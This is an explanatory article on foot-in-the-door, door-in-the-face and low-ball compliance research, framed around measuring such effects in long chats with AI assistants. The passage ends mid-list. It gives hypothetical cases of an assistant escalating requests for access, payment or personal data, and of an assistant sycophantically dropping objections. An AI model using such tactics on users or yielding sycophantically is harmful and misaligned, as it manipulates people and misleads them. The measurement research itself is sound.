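# Measuring sequential compliance effects in long conversations between people and AI assistants

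## What is a sequential compliance effect?

A sequential compliance effect is a change in how likely a person is to agree to one request, caused by an earlier request. The person may have agreed to the earlier request or refused it, and the effect can make them more or less likely to agree to the later one. Social psychologists have studied such effects since the 1960s, mostly in short encounters between strangers, such as phone calls and door-to-door visits. The best-known example is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone asks for something small, gets it, and then asks for something large.

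The same question arises in long conversations with AI assistants, where accepting early proposals may make a person more likely to accept later ones. An assistant that helps someone plan a house move or a diet over two hundred messages makes dozens of proposals, and the person accepts or declines each one. Testing for an effect requires a definition precise enough to measure, and research on people provides most of one.

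### Compliance and persuasion

*Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004), a review of the field, defines compliance as acquiescence to a request. The request may be explicit, or it may be implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning voting. In both cases, the person recognises that someone is urging them to respond in a particular way. Persuasion is a change in what a person believes. Compliance and persuasion often occur together, but either can easily occur without the other. For example, a person may sign a petition to get away from the petitioner without thinking any better of the cause, or may become convinced that they should exercise more but still turn down a gym membership.

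The distinction matters for measurement because people are poor judges of their own compliance. For this reason, *Techniques of Social Influence* (Dolinski, 2016) relies almost entirely on observed behaviour. For example, people are more likely to do a small favour, such as signing a petition, when the stranger who asks lightly touches their arm. Yet when Dolinski asked students to imagine the scene, they were convinced that the touch would make them refuse. A study that asks users whether an assistant's earlier suggestions swayed them is open to the same error.

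### Three techniques

In all the techniques below, something comes before the target request, which is the request whose acceptance the researcher counts. If that something is a separate request, it is called the first request.

In foot-in-the-door, the first request is small and people usually grant it. In Dolinski's example, a wife checks with her husband that they are finally going to paint the hallway. He says yes, and she then suggests remodelling the bathroom too, since the place will be a mess anyway. In a chat, an assistant might ask a user to write down one savings goal and, a few messages later, suggest linking a bank account.

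The door-in-the-face technique does the reverse. The requester opens with a request so large that the other person will almost certainly refuse, then retreats to the target request. *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975) is the standard source for the technique, and a direct replication succeeded in 2021. The science-education publisher JoVE gives the example of an employee who asks for a 30% raise, is refused, and then asks for 10%. A chat assistant for a subscription service could do the same by proposing the annual plan first and a single month after the user declines.

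The low-ball technique differs slightly in that the requester makes only one request, gets agreement, and then reveals the full terms. For example, a car dealer agrees to a discounted price, then withdraws the discount after talking to the manager. An assistant might offer to book a trip, wait for the user to say yes, and then mention that it needs access to their email and a stored payment card. The comparison group for a low-ball should therefore be people who hear the full terms at the outset.

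The two door techniques also depend differently on who makes the second request and when. Cialdini and Goldstein report that door-in-the-face stops working when a different person makes the second request, and that it weakens as the gap between the requests grows. Foot-in-the-door can still work with a different requester and after a delay of two weeks, but it can backfire when the same person makes another request immediately. An assistant in a single chat is one requester with almost no delay between requests, so the setting seems to favor door-in-the-face over foot-in-the-door, the technique usually mentioned in discussions of gradual escalation. However, people may not treat two messages from an assistant the way they treat two requests from a stranger.

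### The experiments of 1966

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, gave foot-in-the-door its name and its first evidence. They ran two experiments in Palo Alto, California.

The first experiment used 156 housewives picked at random from the telephone directory and divided into four groups. A man who claimed to represent the "California Consumers' Group" called three of the groups. In the performance condition, he asked the women whether they would answer some questions about household soaps, and he questioned those who agreed. In the agree-only condition, he made the same request but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would contact them if needed. In the familiarization condition, he described the organisation and the survey but asked for nothing. The control group got no first call.

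Three days later every woman got a call with the target request, which was to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products. In the performance condition 52.8% agreed, compared with 33.3% in the agree-only condition, 27.8% in the familiarization condition and 22.2% in the control. Those percentages fit groups of 36 (with 19, 12, 10 and 8 women agreeing), which makes 144 of the original 156. Presumably the callers failed to reach the other twelve a second time.

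The familiarization condition was meant to rule out the possibility that people are simply more willing to help an organisation they have already heard of. It did so reasonably well, since familiarity alone changed the number of women who complied by only two. Women in the agree-only condition had the chance to say yes to the same small request, but Dolinski notes that their compliance did not differ significantly from the control group's. If agreeing were enough, their compliance should have been closer to the performance group's. Perhaps people need to carry out the favour for the effect to occur, but the agree-only and performance groups differed by seven women, which is too few to be confident.

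In the second, more famous experiment, the researchers approached every third or fourth home along blocks in different neighbourhoods, and they randomly assigned whole blocks to one of five conditions. In four of these, someone came to the door with a small first request, which was either to display a three-inch-square sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. The fifth group got no first request. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which home was in which condition, asked each resident to accept a badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign was so large that it would have hidden much of the house.

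| First request | People in group | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Safe-driving petition | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| "Keep California beautiful" petition | 19 | 47.4% |
| None (control) | 24 | 16.7% |

The groups add up to 112 people, 105 of them women. A first request that matched the second in both issue and kind of task raised agreement by 59 percentage points over the control. It seems more surprising that a petition about scenery, presented by a different visitor, raised agreement to a traffic sign by about 31 points. Neighbours on a block shared a condition and tend to resemble one another, so these estimates are less precise than they would be with 112 independent households.

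### Asked, or agreed?

The original paper on the sign study does not support the usual account, that people agreed to the big sign because they had agreed to the small one. A W. W. Norton textbook, for example, says that virtually all the residents accepted the small sign and that 76% of them then took the large one. But the paper's figures for the four experimental groups cover everyone the researchers approached, "regardless of whether or not they agreed to the small request," according to *The safe-driving sign study*, a 2022 post on Macmillan Learning's blog for psychology teachers. Freedman and Fraser did not report what share agreed to the small request, only that it did not differ much between conditions.

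The 76% is the rate among people who had been asked to display a small sign, whether or not they agreed. The textbook version is effectively the same if nearly all of them said yes. If only half did, the experiment would show that being approached earlier makes people more compliant, but not that saying yes earlier does. The first experiment is a reason not to assume that nearly everyone agreed. Dolinski writes that the "vast majority" of women answered the soap questions, but the passage that Macmillan Learning reproduces from the paper gives the figure as about two thirds.

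The experiment analyzes everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who refused the first request. Medical statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison, and it is safer than excluding the refusers. The people who accept a small request were probably more obliging to begin with. If we dropped the refusers from one group but kept their counterparts in the other, some of the difference would reflect who was left in each group.

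None of the women who refused the soap survey later agreed to the inventory. As Macmillan Learning points out, every yes to the inventory therefore came from a woman who had accepted the survey, so the published 52.8% understates compliance among accepters. If two thirds of the 36 women in the performance condition accepted, the rate among them was 19 out of 24, or 79%. The control group's 22.2% is not directly comparable, because that group also includes women who would have refused the survey if asked. If they too make up a third of the group and would all have refused the inventory, the control group's eight yeses came from about 24 women, a rate of 33%. The effect among accepters is then about 46 points, rather than the 57 points obtained by comparing 79% with 22.2%. Unlike the intention-to-treat figure, this estimate depends on an assumption about how women in the control group would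 have responded to a survey they were never offered.

### The quantity to measure

The basic quantity is a difference between two probabilities:

P(yes to target | first request made) − P(yes to target | target request alone)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second term is the direct-request control, in which people receive the target request without an earlier request. The target request must be worded the same way in both groups, or the subtraction mixes the effect of the sequence with the effect of the wording. The first term requires only that the earlier request was "made", whereas the textbook account would require that it was "accepted".

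For the performance and control groups in the soap experiment, the formula gives 52.8% − 22.2%, or 30.6 percentage points. Statisticians call this the risk difference because the term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness. It is the easiest measure to interpret. Of every hundred women, about 31 more agreed to the inventory when the soap survey came first. With 36 women in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 52 points.

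The odds ratio is the odds of a yes in one group divided by the odds in the other, where the odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. The odds were 0.528/0.472, or 1.12, in the performance group and 0.222/0.778, or 0.29, in the control group, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. The ratio of the two percentages is 2.4, so people in the performance group agreed 2.4 times as often, not 3.9 times as often, as readers often assume from the odds ratio.

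The third common measure is the correlation r. Code each woman's group as 0 or 1 and her answer as 0 or 1, and r expresses how closely the two columns go together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. For two groups of equal size it reduces to

r = (p₁ − p₀) / (2√(p̄(1 − p̄)))

where p₁ and p₀ are the two agreement rates and p̄ is their average, here 37.5%. That gives 0.306/0.968, or 0.32.

These measures can give different impressions of the same influence, especially when few people grant the target request. Suppose only 2% of users would agree to something an assistant asked for directly, and an earlier small request multiplied the odds of agreement by the same 3.9. Agreement would rise to about 7.4%. The odds ratio is unchanged, but the risk difference is now about 5 points and r has fallen to 0.13. A reader who saw only r might call the effect weak, even though it would mean more than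 five million extra acceptances among a company's hundred million users.

### Escalating agreement in a dialogue

Escalating agreement is a broader idea. It means that one party agrees more, or more readily, as a conversation goes on, whatever the cause. A transcript in which someone accepts more and more proposals is an example, but it is not enough to establish a sequential compliance effect. The later proposals may be better because the assistant has learned what the person wants, or the person may have tried the earlier advice and found that it worked. Across many conversations, agreement may also appear to rise because people who kept disagreeing left early, so only the more agreeable ones are counted later on.

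Sometimes the person complies with the assistant's proposals. For example, someone who wants help with sleep might accept a fixed bedtime, then a nightly log, then a paid programme. The formula above applies directly to this case, with the person's answer to the last proposal as the outcome.

Sometimes the assistant yields to the user. For example, a user presents a business plan, and the assistant raises two serious objections. The user pushes back, and thirty messages later the assistant has dropped its objections, although the plan hasn't changed. AI researchers call the general tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The same subtraction works with the roles swapped, comparing the model's answer to a fixed question with and without the earlier exchange. But the result measures a change in the model's answers and doesn't show whether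 the user's beliefs or choices changed.

The two can also reinforce each other. For example, a user mentions a mild suspicion about a colleague, and the assistant calls it understandable. The user then states it more firmly, the assistant accepts that too, and they are soon drafting a formal complaint that neither would have proposed at the start. A researcher can't tell from the transcript alone how much each side contributed, because each message both responds to the last one and influences the next. Measuring this requires holding one side fixed, either by scripting the assistant's replies and observing the person or by scripting the user's messages and observing the model.

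## How well have these effects held up in social psychology?

Researchers have tested the three techniques for about sixty years, and on average all three raise agreement. The average effects are much smaller than those reported in 1966, and they vary with who asks, what they ask for, and how soon. Researchers have run few direct replications, which repeat an old experiment as closely as possible. A large one in Germany reproduced the door-in-the-face effect, but foot-in-the-door worked in only one of four attempts in Poland and Ukraine.

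Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, in which researchers collect every study they can find on a question, convert the results to a common scale and average them, usually giving larger studies more weight. The average depends on which studies they find, and studies that report no effect are harder to publish and so harder to find.

### How big is a correlation of .17?

In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) pooled the early experiments and found correlations of .17 for foot-in-the-door and .15 for door-in-the-face. They called both effects small even under optimal conditions, so a typical study would presumably show smaller ones.

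These correlations convert easily into percentages. When half of all the people in the experiment comply, the divisor in the formula for r is 1, so r equals the difference between the two agreement rates. A correlation of .17 then means that 58.5% of people agree to the target request after a small first request, compared with 41.5% of those who hear only the target request.

Seventeen points is also the largest gap this correlation can represent. If only 10% of people comply overall, an r of .17 means that 15.1% comply in one group and 4.9% in the other. That gap is about ten points, but the compliance rate is still about three times as high in the first group.

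The famous results were much larger. The correlation was .32 in the 1966 soap experiment and works out to about .59 for the small safe-driving sign.

### Foot-in-the-door

Beaman and colleagues averaged the results of the foot-in-the-door experiments a year before Dillard and colleagues did. Reviews by Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986), Burger (1999), and Pascual and Guéguen (2005) followed. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that all five reviews found that people who grant a small request tend to be more willing to grant another. The reviews differ more on the conditions necessary for the technique to work.

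Dillard and colleagues concluded that the foot-in-the-door technique needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public cause. They also found that offering an incentive for the first request weakens the effect, and later reviews agreed. The delay between the requests made little difference. Dolinski, citing the review by Fern and colleagues, adds that the technique works whether one person makes both requests or two people make one each.

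The reviews disagree about how large the first request should be. Dolinski summarizes the three reviews from the 1980s as finding that its difficulty matters relatively little, but Ferguson and colleagues cite Burger's review as evidence that larger first requests work better. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, also addressed the failures, including the experiments in which a first request lowered compliance. He argued that several psychological processes operate at once, and that their combined effect can raise or lower compliance.

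One experiment shows how an average can hide a failure of this kind. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999), people who had agreed to a small request heard a larger one either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. They agreed to the larger request more often than a control group in three of the four combinations, but the technique backfired when the same person asked again immediately.

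A reviewer who looked only at delay, or only at the requester, could easily miss the backfire, because it would be averaged with a condition in which the technique worked. The backfire is also more striking than it looks, because excluding people who refused the small request should have favored the technique.

The most recent estimate for foot-in-the-door comes from Ferguson and colleagues, who were studying the broader question of whether doing something good makes people behave better or worse afterwards. Psychologists have evidence for both. After a good deed, people sometimes seem to feel free to misbehave, which is called moral licensing, and sometimes they do more good deeds. Ferguson and colleagues collected 217 effects from experiments with 31,242 participants, and 37 came from foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests.

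Ferguson and colleagues measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The foot-in-the-door average was g = −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.29). It is negative because they gave moral licensing the positive sign, and it means that people who had granted the first request were more helpful than the control group.

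A g of 0.44 (ignoring the sign) corresponds to a correlation of about .21, using the standard conversion r = g/√(g² + 4). That is a difference of about 21 percentage points in compliance when half of people comply overall. The confidence interval for the correlation runs from about .14 to .28, so the estimate is compatible with the .17 from forty years earlier. The estimate of .21 is slightly above the middle of the range for effects in social psychology.

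The effect also varies a lot from study to study. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.35, not counting the random error within each study. If those effects follow a bell curve, a small first request would reduce compliance in about one situation in ten.

If people simply liked to be consistent, I would expect any good deed to make another more likely, but the rest of the data doesn't show this. In 109 effects from other literatures, where people did, recalled or imagined something good and then had a chance to do something else good, the average was 0.03 in the licensing direction, which is practically zero. Foot-in-the-door studies differ from these in that they always involve requests for help, and the second request is larger than the first. They also differ in label, because Ferguson and colleagues sorted studies by whether the researchers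 had described their own work as foot-in-the-door. Ferguson and colleagues say that results in the opposite direction may have gone unpublished for years because they didn't fit.

### Door-in-the-face, in words and in deeds

Reviewers of the door-in-the-face literature usefully separate people who say they will do something from people who do it. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports an average correlation of .14 across 89 comparisons of verbal compliance and .08 across 53 comparisons of behavioral compliance. In 2012, the averages were .126 across 78 verbal comparisons and .052 across 39 behavioral comparisons, and the behavioral average was not statistically significant.

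The effect on what people promise is nearly twice the effect on what they do. If half of people comply overall, the 2025 averages mean a gap between groups of 14 percentage points for promises and 8 for actions. In practice, fewer people turn up to volunteer than offer to, which shrinks the second gap further. If 10% turn up overall, a correlation of .08 means that 12.4% turn up in one group and 7.6% in the other.

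In both the 2012 and 2025 averages, the technique has more effect on promises when few people would grant the target request anyway. In the 2012 averages, it worked better for volunteering and taking part in research than for other requests, such as donations, but in the 2025 averages it worked better for money than for volunteering, at least in behavior. The effect on behavior also grew over the years, while the effect on promises stayed much the same. These patterns come from comparing different studies, so the apparent differences between kinds of request may be due to something else, such as whether the researchers approached students.

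Reviewers of foot-in-the-door studies have been less careful to separate promises from deeds. Ferguson and colleagues counted signing up to volunteer as real behavior if the person believed the request was genuine. That is reasonable for their purposes, since a real promise differs from an answer to a hypothetical question, but their estimate of 0.44 therefore mixes promises with deeds. If the foot-in-the-door effect shrinks as much between promises and deeds as the door-in-the-face effect does, its effect on deeds is considerably smaller than 0.44.

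### Low-ball

Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, found 19 published experiments on the low-ball, and raw numbers are available for all of them. With all participants pooled, 53.7% of the low-ball groups complied, compared with 32.6% of the control groups, which heard the full terms from the start. The correlation was .21 and the odds ratio 2.41.

Adding up people from different experiments is crude, because some experiments had many more people in one group than in the other. It makes little difference here, since the gap is still about 22 points when each low-ball group is compared only with its own control and larger studies get more weight. The rows of the published table also add up to 40 more people than its stated total, but correcting this error changes the gap by less than half a point.

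How much the request increases matters more than any of this. In one experiment that Burger and Caputo describe, researchers asked people to give a total of $2 to the American Cancer Society. Of those asked for the full $2 at the outset, 26.3% gave it. Others agreed to a smaller amount before being asked for the rest.

| Amount first agreed to | Final amount | Gave the full $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $2 | 40.5% |
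| $1.00 | $2 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | $2 | 10.8% |
| None (control) | $2 | 26.3% |

The low-ball raised compliance only when the increase in cost was smallest. Burger and Caputo then looked for the same pattern in other studies. In the five where the final cost was at least 50% higher than the initial one, 27.6% of people in the low-ball groups complied, compared with 35.5% of the controls. That difference could be due to chance, but all four experiments in which the low-ball failed to raise compliance involved large cost increases.

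The averages for the three techniques are then as follows. The last column assumes that half of people comply overall.

| Technique | Source | Average effect | Gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door, optimal conditions | Dillard and colleagues | r = .17 | 17 points |
| Foot-in-the-door, prosocial requests | Ferguson and colleagues | g = 0.44 (r ≈ .21) | 21 points |
| Door-in-the-face, promises | *50-Year review* | r = .14 | 14 points |
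| Door-in-the-face, behavior | *50-Year review* | r = .08 | 8 points |
| Low-ball | Burger and Caputo | r = .21 | 21 points |

The figures in this table aren't comparable enough to rank the techniques, because the low-ball studies compare people who have already agreed to the same action with people who haven't, and the foot-in-the-door figures come only from charitable requests.

### What missing studies could do to the averages

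Publication bias arises when studies with significant results are more likely to be published than studies without them. Its effect depends heavily on sample size, and the samples here are small. The median foot-in-the-door study in the collection by Ferguson and colleagues had 74 participants, or about 37 in each group.

With groups of that size and about half of people complying, the groups' compliance rates must differ by roughly 23 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 17 points, a study would get a significant result only about three times in ten, when chance pushed the observed difference up. If journals published only those studies, the average published difference would be about 30 points.

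If the technique had no effect, about one study in forty would still find a significant difference in the expected direction, and the average difference in those studies would be 27 points. A reader who saw only the significant results could barely tell a real effect from no effect. Actual journals are not that strict, and this literature contains many nonsignificant results, but the example shows why a large published average is weak evidence by itself.

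Ferguson and colleagues first plotted each effect against its precision to see whether nonsignificant results were missing, and saw no obvious gap among the foot-in-the-door studies. They then tested whether less precise studies reported larger effects, a pattern that selective publication tends to produce. They found no such trend, but with 37 effects the test was too imprecise to rule one out.

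Finally, Ferguson and colleagues fitted a selection model, which estimates how much more likely significant results are to make it into the collection and corrects the average for this. The results did suggest bias, but the correction raised the estimate from 0.44 to 0.47, which is odd because correcting for missing null results should move it towards zero. They do not treat the corrected figure as the true effect. They conclude that the average may be too high, and advise researchers planning new studies to treat it as an upper estimate.

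Their caution seems right to me, partly because they asked researchers for unpublished results and none of the 58 effects they received came from a foot-in-the-door study. Many of the older experiments date from the 1970s and 1980s, and anyone looking for unpublished results from that period is unlikely to find them.

In the same article, moral licensing had an average effect of 0.25 in studies that gave people a chance to do something bad, but the selection model reduced this to practically zero. One of the best-known licensing experiments originally found an effect of 0.87 standard deviations. When a group of laboratories repeated it with more than three thousand participants, they still found an effect, but it was only 0.15. The foot-in-the-door effect might not shrink as much, and its statistical checks look better, but it has never been tested on that scale.

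Burger and Caputo did not correct for missing low-ball studies, and they included only articles published in English. Their table allows a rough check for selective publication. Compliance was higher in the low-ball group than in the control group by an average of about 18 percentage points in the four experiments with more than 140 people, and by about 26 points in the other fifteen. Selective publication would produce that pattern, but roughly half of the difference is due to a single study in which 75% of the low-ball group and only 4% of the controls complied. The door-in-the-face averages of .14 and .08 are weighted by study, which does not correct for unpublished results.

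### Repeating the original experiments

A direct replication avoids much of this difficulty if someone publishes it whatever the result. The best one in this area tested door-in-the-face. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) repeated a 1975 experiment in which researchers asked people on a university campus to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours.

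Some people first refused a request to volunteer at a juvenile detention center for two years, then heard a smaller request about a trip to the zoo. Others heard only the zoo request. A third group heard a different request of about the same size before the zoo request, to test whether being asked for two things is enough to make people agree. It was not enough, because people who had refused the extreme request agreed to the zoo trip more often than either of the other groups, at rates similar to those of 1975.

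The replication was also much larger than the original. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow writes that his team approached 410 people in Cologne, compared with 72 in the original study at Arizona State University. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 137 people instead of 24, which reduces the margin of error on a difference between two groups from around 28 percentage points to around 12.

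The replication is still a single study on a single campus. FORRT, an open-science organization that keeps an atlas of replications, lists no other direct replication of the experiment by Cialdini and colleagues. Genschow suspects that researchers avoid repeating these older studies because they take so much work. Someone has to train research assistants to play a part and send them out to talk to strangers, whereas many newer experiments need only a questionnaire.

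Foot-in-the-door has held up less well. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated Freedman and Fraser's experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. They report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. They also note that no later study has found an effect as large as the original.

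We should expect this last point if the 1966 experiments somewhat overestimated the effect by chance. Their groups had about 19 to 36 people, so only a large difference would have been statistically significant. A more typical effect of 17 points would often not be significant in a study of similar size, so three nonsignificant results don't show that the effect is zero. A significant result in one country and a nonsignificant one in the other also don't establish that Ukrainians and Poles respond differently.

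Overall compliance also fell between 2003 and 2013. People may have become more suspicious of strangers with surveys. If so, a first request would put them on guard as much as it encouraged them to agree to a second. But Ferguson and colleagues found no decline in the effect across foot-in-the-door studies published between 1972 and 2018, so if there was a change, it doesn't appear in the wider literature.

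A preregistered test of foot-in-the-door at several sites would help a great deal, but none appears to have been published between 2020 and 2026. Preregistration means that researchers commit to their hypothesis and analysis before they collect the data, so they can't search for an analysis that gives the result they want. *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* (2024) tested cognitive dissonance, one possible explanation for foot-in-the-door, and cast doubt on the standard dissonance experiment.

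Small-scale evidence is mixed even for the kind of request that should suit foot-in-the-door best. The 2022 paper *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* examines whether small gestures, such as wearing a ribbon for blood donation, lead people to do more. It cites earlier studies in which they did and others in which they didn't, including some of each on blood donation.

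### Which results apply to a chat?

A chat has one requester and little delay between requests. Foot-in-the-door backfired under those conditions for Chartrand and colleagues, but other experiments suggest that it doesn't always. Dolinski describes one in which students gave more readily to a heart-disease charity after answering a few survey questions about it in the same encounter. In another, telephone interviewers who began with mildly personal questions raised the share of people who answered intrusive ones, such as those about income or pornography, by at least ten percentage points.

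The telephone study is probably the closer match to a chat, because its questions became more personal within one conversation and each followed naturally from the last. People may resent a second favor more than a further step in something they have already begun. If so, an assistant that gradually asks for more personal information could be more effective than one that asks for a small favor and then an unrelated large one. None of the reviews tests this directly.

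The 37 effects collected by Ferguson and colleagues also come from conditions closer to a chat than those of the 1966 experiments, because the collection includes only studies in which both behaviors took place in a single session, not days apart. However, some of those studies used two different requesters. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies where the same people seemed to be watching both behaviors and studies where they didn't, but they tested this across the whole collection and not for foot-in-the-door separately.

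The type of request is a bigger problem. Nearly all of this research concerns requests to help others, and Dillard and colleagues found that foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face both need a prosocial topic. An assistant more often proposes something for the user's own benefit, such as a budget or a paid upgrade. The user also usually gets something in return for each early yes, and rewards weaken foot-in-the-door. On this evidence, the average of 0.44 for charitable requests is a poor guide to how many users would buy a subscription after accepting a free meal plan.

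Door-in-the-face fits a chat better, since Dillard and colleagues found that it needs a brief delay between requests, and by 2012 it had raised verbal compliance across a variety of communication media. But it has the same bias towards good causes. Transcripts also need careful reading, because people don't always do what they promise. A user who types "OK, I'll cancel the gym and start running" has complied verbally, and a researcher who counts that as success may be measuring the effect on promises, which is larger than the effect on behavior.

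The low-ball seems to me the best match for AI assistants, although people discuss it least in connection with them. Burger and Petty found in two studies that it weakened or disappeared when a different person announced the added demand, but in a chat the same assistant can announce it. Burger and Cornelius found that it worked less well when the requester interrupted people before they could say yes, and chat users usually type an answer. It also works best when the added demand is small. All of these conditions are met when an assistant gets agreement to book a hotel and then mentions a modest service fee, or agrees to summarize a document and then asks for access to the folder it is in.

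## Why would one yes lead to another?

Whether the foot-in-the-door effect also occurs in conversations with AI assistants depends partly on what causes it, which psychologists haven't settled. They have proposed more than half a dozen explanations, and nearly all of them predict the basic result. Experiments that change one detail, such as paying people for the first favor or sending someone new to make the second request, are more informative because the explanations predict different results for those cases.

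### Self-perception

Freedman and Fraser suggested in 1966 that someone who grants a small request may become, in their own eyes, "the kind of person who does this sort of thing." The psychologist Daryl Bem developed the same idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people often learn about their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they do. In Dolinski's example, a woman concludes that she must like soap operas because she watches them every day. She would not conclude this if someone were paying her to watch.

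In the theory's account of foot-in-the-door, a person does a small favor, finds no pressure or payment that would explain it, and decides that she must be helpful or must care about the cause. Agreeing to the larger request then fits her new view of herself. Because she keeps that view, the effect should persist even if the larger request comes after a delay or from someone else. It should weaken if she had an obvious outside reason for the first favor.

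Offering payment for the first request does weaken the effect. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir phoned people to ask for a five-minute conversation about pedestrian safety and offered half of them $1.50. Two days later, someone else asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of the people who were offered no money, 64.3% agreed, compared with 45% of a control group and 33.3% of those offered $1.50. However, the paid group may have agreed less often because they expected payment again.

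An experiment by Uranowitz avoids that problem. A man asked women in a supermarket to watch his shopping bag while he looked for either a lost dollar or a lost wallet. Almost anyone would help someone who had lost a wallet, so agreeing to that request reveals less about the helper. Soon afterwards, a different experimenter dropped a parcel. Of the women who had watched the bag while the man looked for his dollar, 80% told her she had dropped it, compared with 45% of those who had helped with the wallet and 35% of a control group. She hadn't asked them for anything, so pressure to comply can't explain the difference.

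Direct tests have been less supportive. Gorassini and Olson asked people for a few minutes' help, had them rate their own altruism, and then asked them to take part in a long experiment. The favor raised both self-rated altruism and compliance, but the people who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely than the control group to agree.

Burger and Caldwell found what the theory predicts. Their participants wrote and signed a short statement in support of homeless people, then rated themselves as more altruistic. Those ratings predicted who would agree to help the homeless several days later. Dolinski knew of no other direct test that had succeeded, and he suspected that the altruism questionnaire may have prompted people to think about their character.

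Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the effect in students with a clear sense of who they are. This suggests that self-image matters somehow, but self-perception theory doesn't obviously predict the result, since people who are sure of themselves should learn less about themselves from doing one favor.

### Forty other requests

*People in a freezer* (Dolinski, 2009) raises a more basic objection. The average gap between the two requests in foot-in-the-door experiments was 4.4 days. If one small favor changes a person's self-image, the other requests she grants or refuses during those days should change it too.

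To find out how many requests people receive in daily life, Dolinski asked twelve students to keep a diary of every request over four days. They recorded 9.3 a day and granted 76% of them. Another twelve students texted him after each request for three days. They reported 11.8 a day and granted 62%. At those rates, a person receives forty to fifty requests during the average gap between the first request and the second, and refuses ten to twenty of them. Yet people's views of themselves are fairly stable. Dolinski writes that the theory treats participants as if they spent that gap in a freezer.

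The other requests don't bias the experiments, because the control group receives them just as often. The objection is that one favor among forty should hardly change anyone's self-image, yet the average foot-in-the-door effect isn't negligible.

Dolinski anticipates one defense of the theory, that most everyday requests are trivial and only those similar to the target request matter. The 1966 sign experiment found a large effect even when the two requests had little in common, and nine of his twelve diary students had been asked to fill in a questionnaire, which is also what many of these experiments ask for. Gamian-Wilk (2017), in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still defends a role for self-image and argues that there may be two foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms.

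In his later book, Dolinski proposes his own fix. In his version, people grant small favors automatically, without asking themselves why. Only the harder request makes them think, and they may then remember the earlier favor, notice that nobody forced them to do it, and draw a conclusion about themselves. This conclusion doesn't have to be stored between the two requests, but people do have to remember the first favor.

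### Consistency and commitment

Robert Cialdini's simpler explanation is that people like to act in line with what they have already said or done, so someone who remembers granting a similar request feels some pressure to grant the new one. Dolinski exempts this explanation from his objection because it doesn't require people to change how they see themselves.

If people agree again to stay consistent, the effect should be stronger in those who value consistency more. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom used a questionnaire to measure how much participants valued consistency. Later, a caller asked some of them three quick questions about television and then asked them to complete a 50-item survey. The caller asked the others only to complete the survey.

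| Preference for consistency | Small request first | Survey request only |
|---|---|---|
| High | 66% (33 of 50) | 50% (27 of 54) |
| Low | 68% (45 of 66) | 71% (49 of 69) |

The small request raised agreement by 16 points among people with a high preference for consistency and lowered it by about 3 among the rest. Cialdini predicted this pattern, but both the 16-point increase (95% confidence interval about −3 to 35) and the contrast between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

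The explanations also differ on whether agreeing to the first request is enough to make people more likely to agree to the next. A promise should be enough to create pressure to be consistent, whereas self-perception works better if people have done something. The low-ball technique favors the commitment explanation, because people have agreed but not yet acted when they learn everything the request involves. The 1966 soap experiment favors self-perception, although only seven more women agreed to the second request after carrying out the first than after just agreeing to it.

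In one of Dolinski's experiments, a man asked passers-by the way to a street that didn't exist, so they could only apologize. A little further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag, and 58% agreed, compared with 34% of those who hadn't met the man. The passers-by had promised the man nothing, so the result fits self-perception better than commitment.

### Cognitive dissonance and a failed replication

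Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and try to relieve the discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance. Someone who has just helped a charity might feel this discomfort at the thought of refusing it. She might also have come to value the charity more to justify her effort. If she were paid, the money would be enough to justify it, so the payment experiments can't distinguish dissonance from self-perception.

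Dissonance researchers have relied heavily on a procedure called induced compliance. They get people to write arguments for something they oppose, and remind some of them that they are free to decline. Those people can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should change their minds more to reduce the inconsistency.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based the design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper. That experiment had ten people in each group and found an implausibly large difference of 2.4 standard deviations.

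In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees. They then had five minutes to write, in one of three conditions:

- In the high-choice condition, the experimenter reminded them that the task was voluntary and asked whether they were willing to do it. They then wrote arguments in favor of the increase.
- In the low-choice condition, they wrote the same arguments, but the experimenter simply told them to begin.
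- In the neutral condition, they had the same freedom to decline as the high-choice group but suggested other topics for the university to look into.

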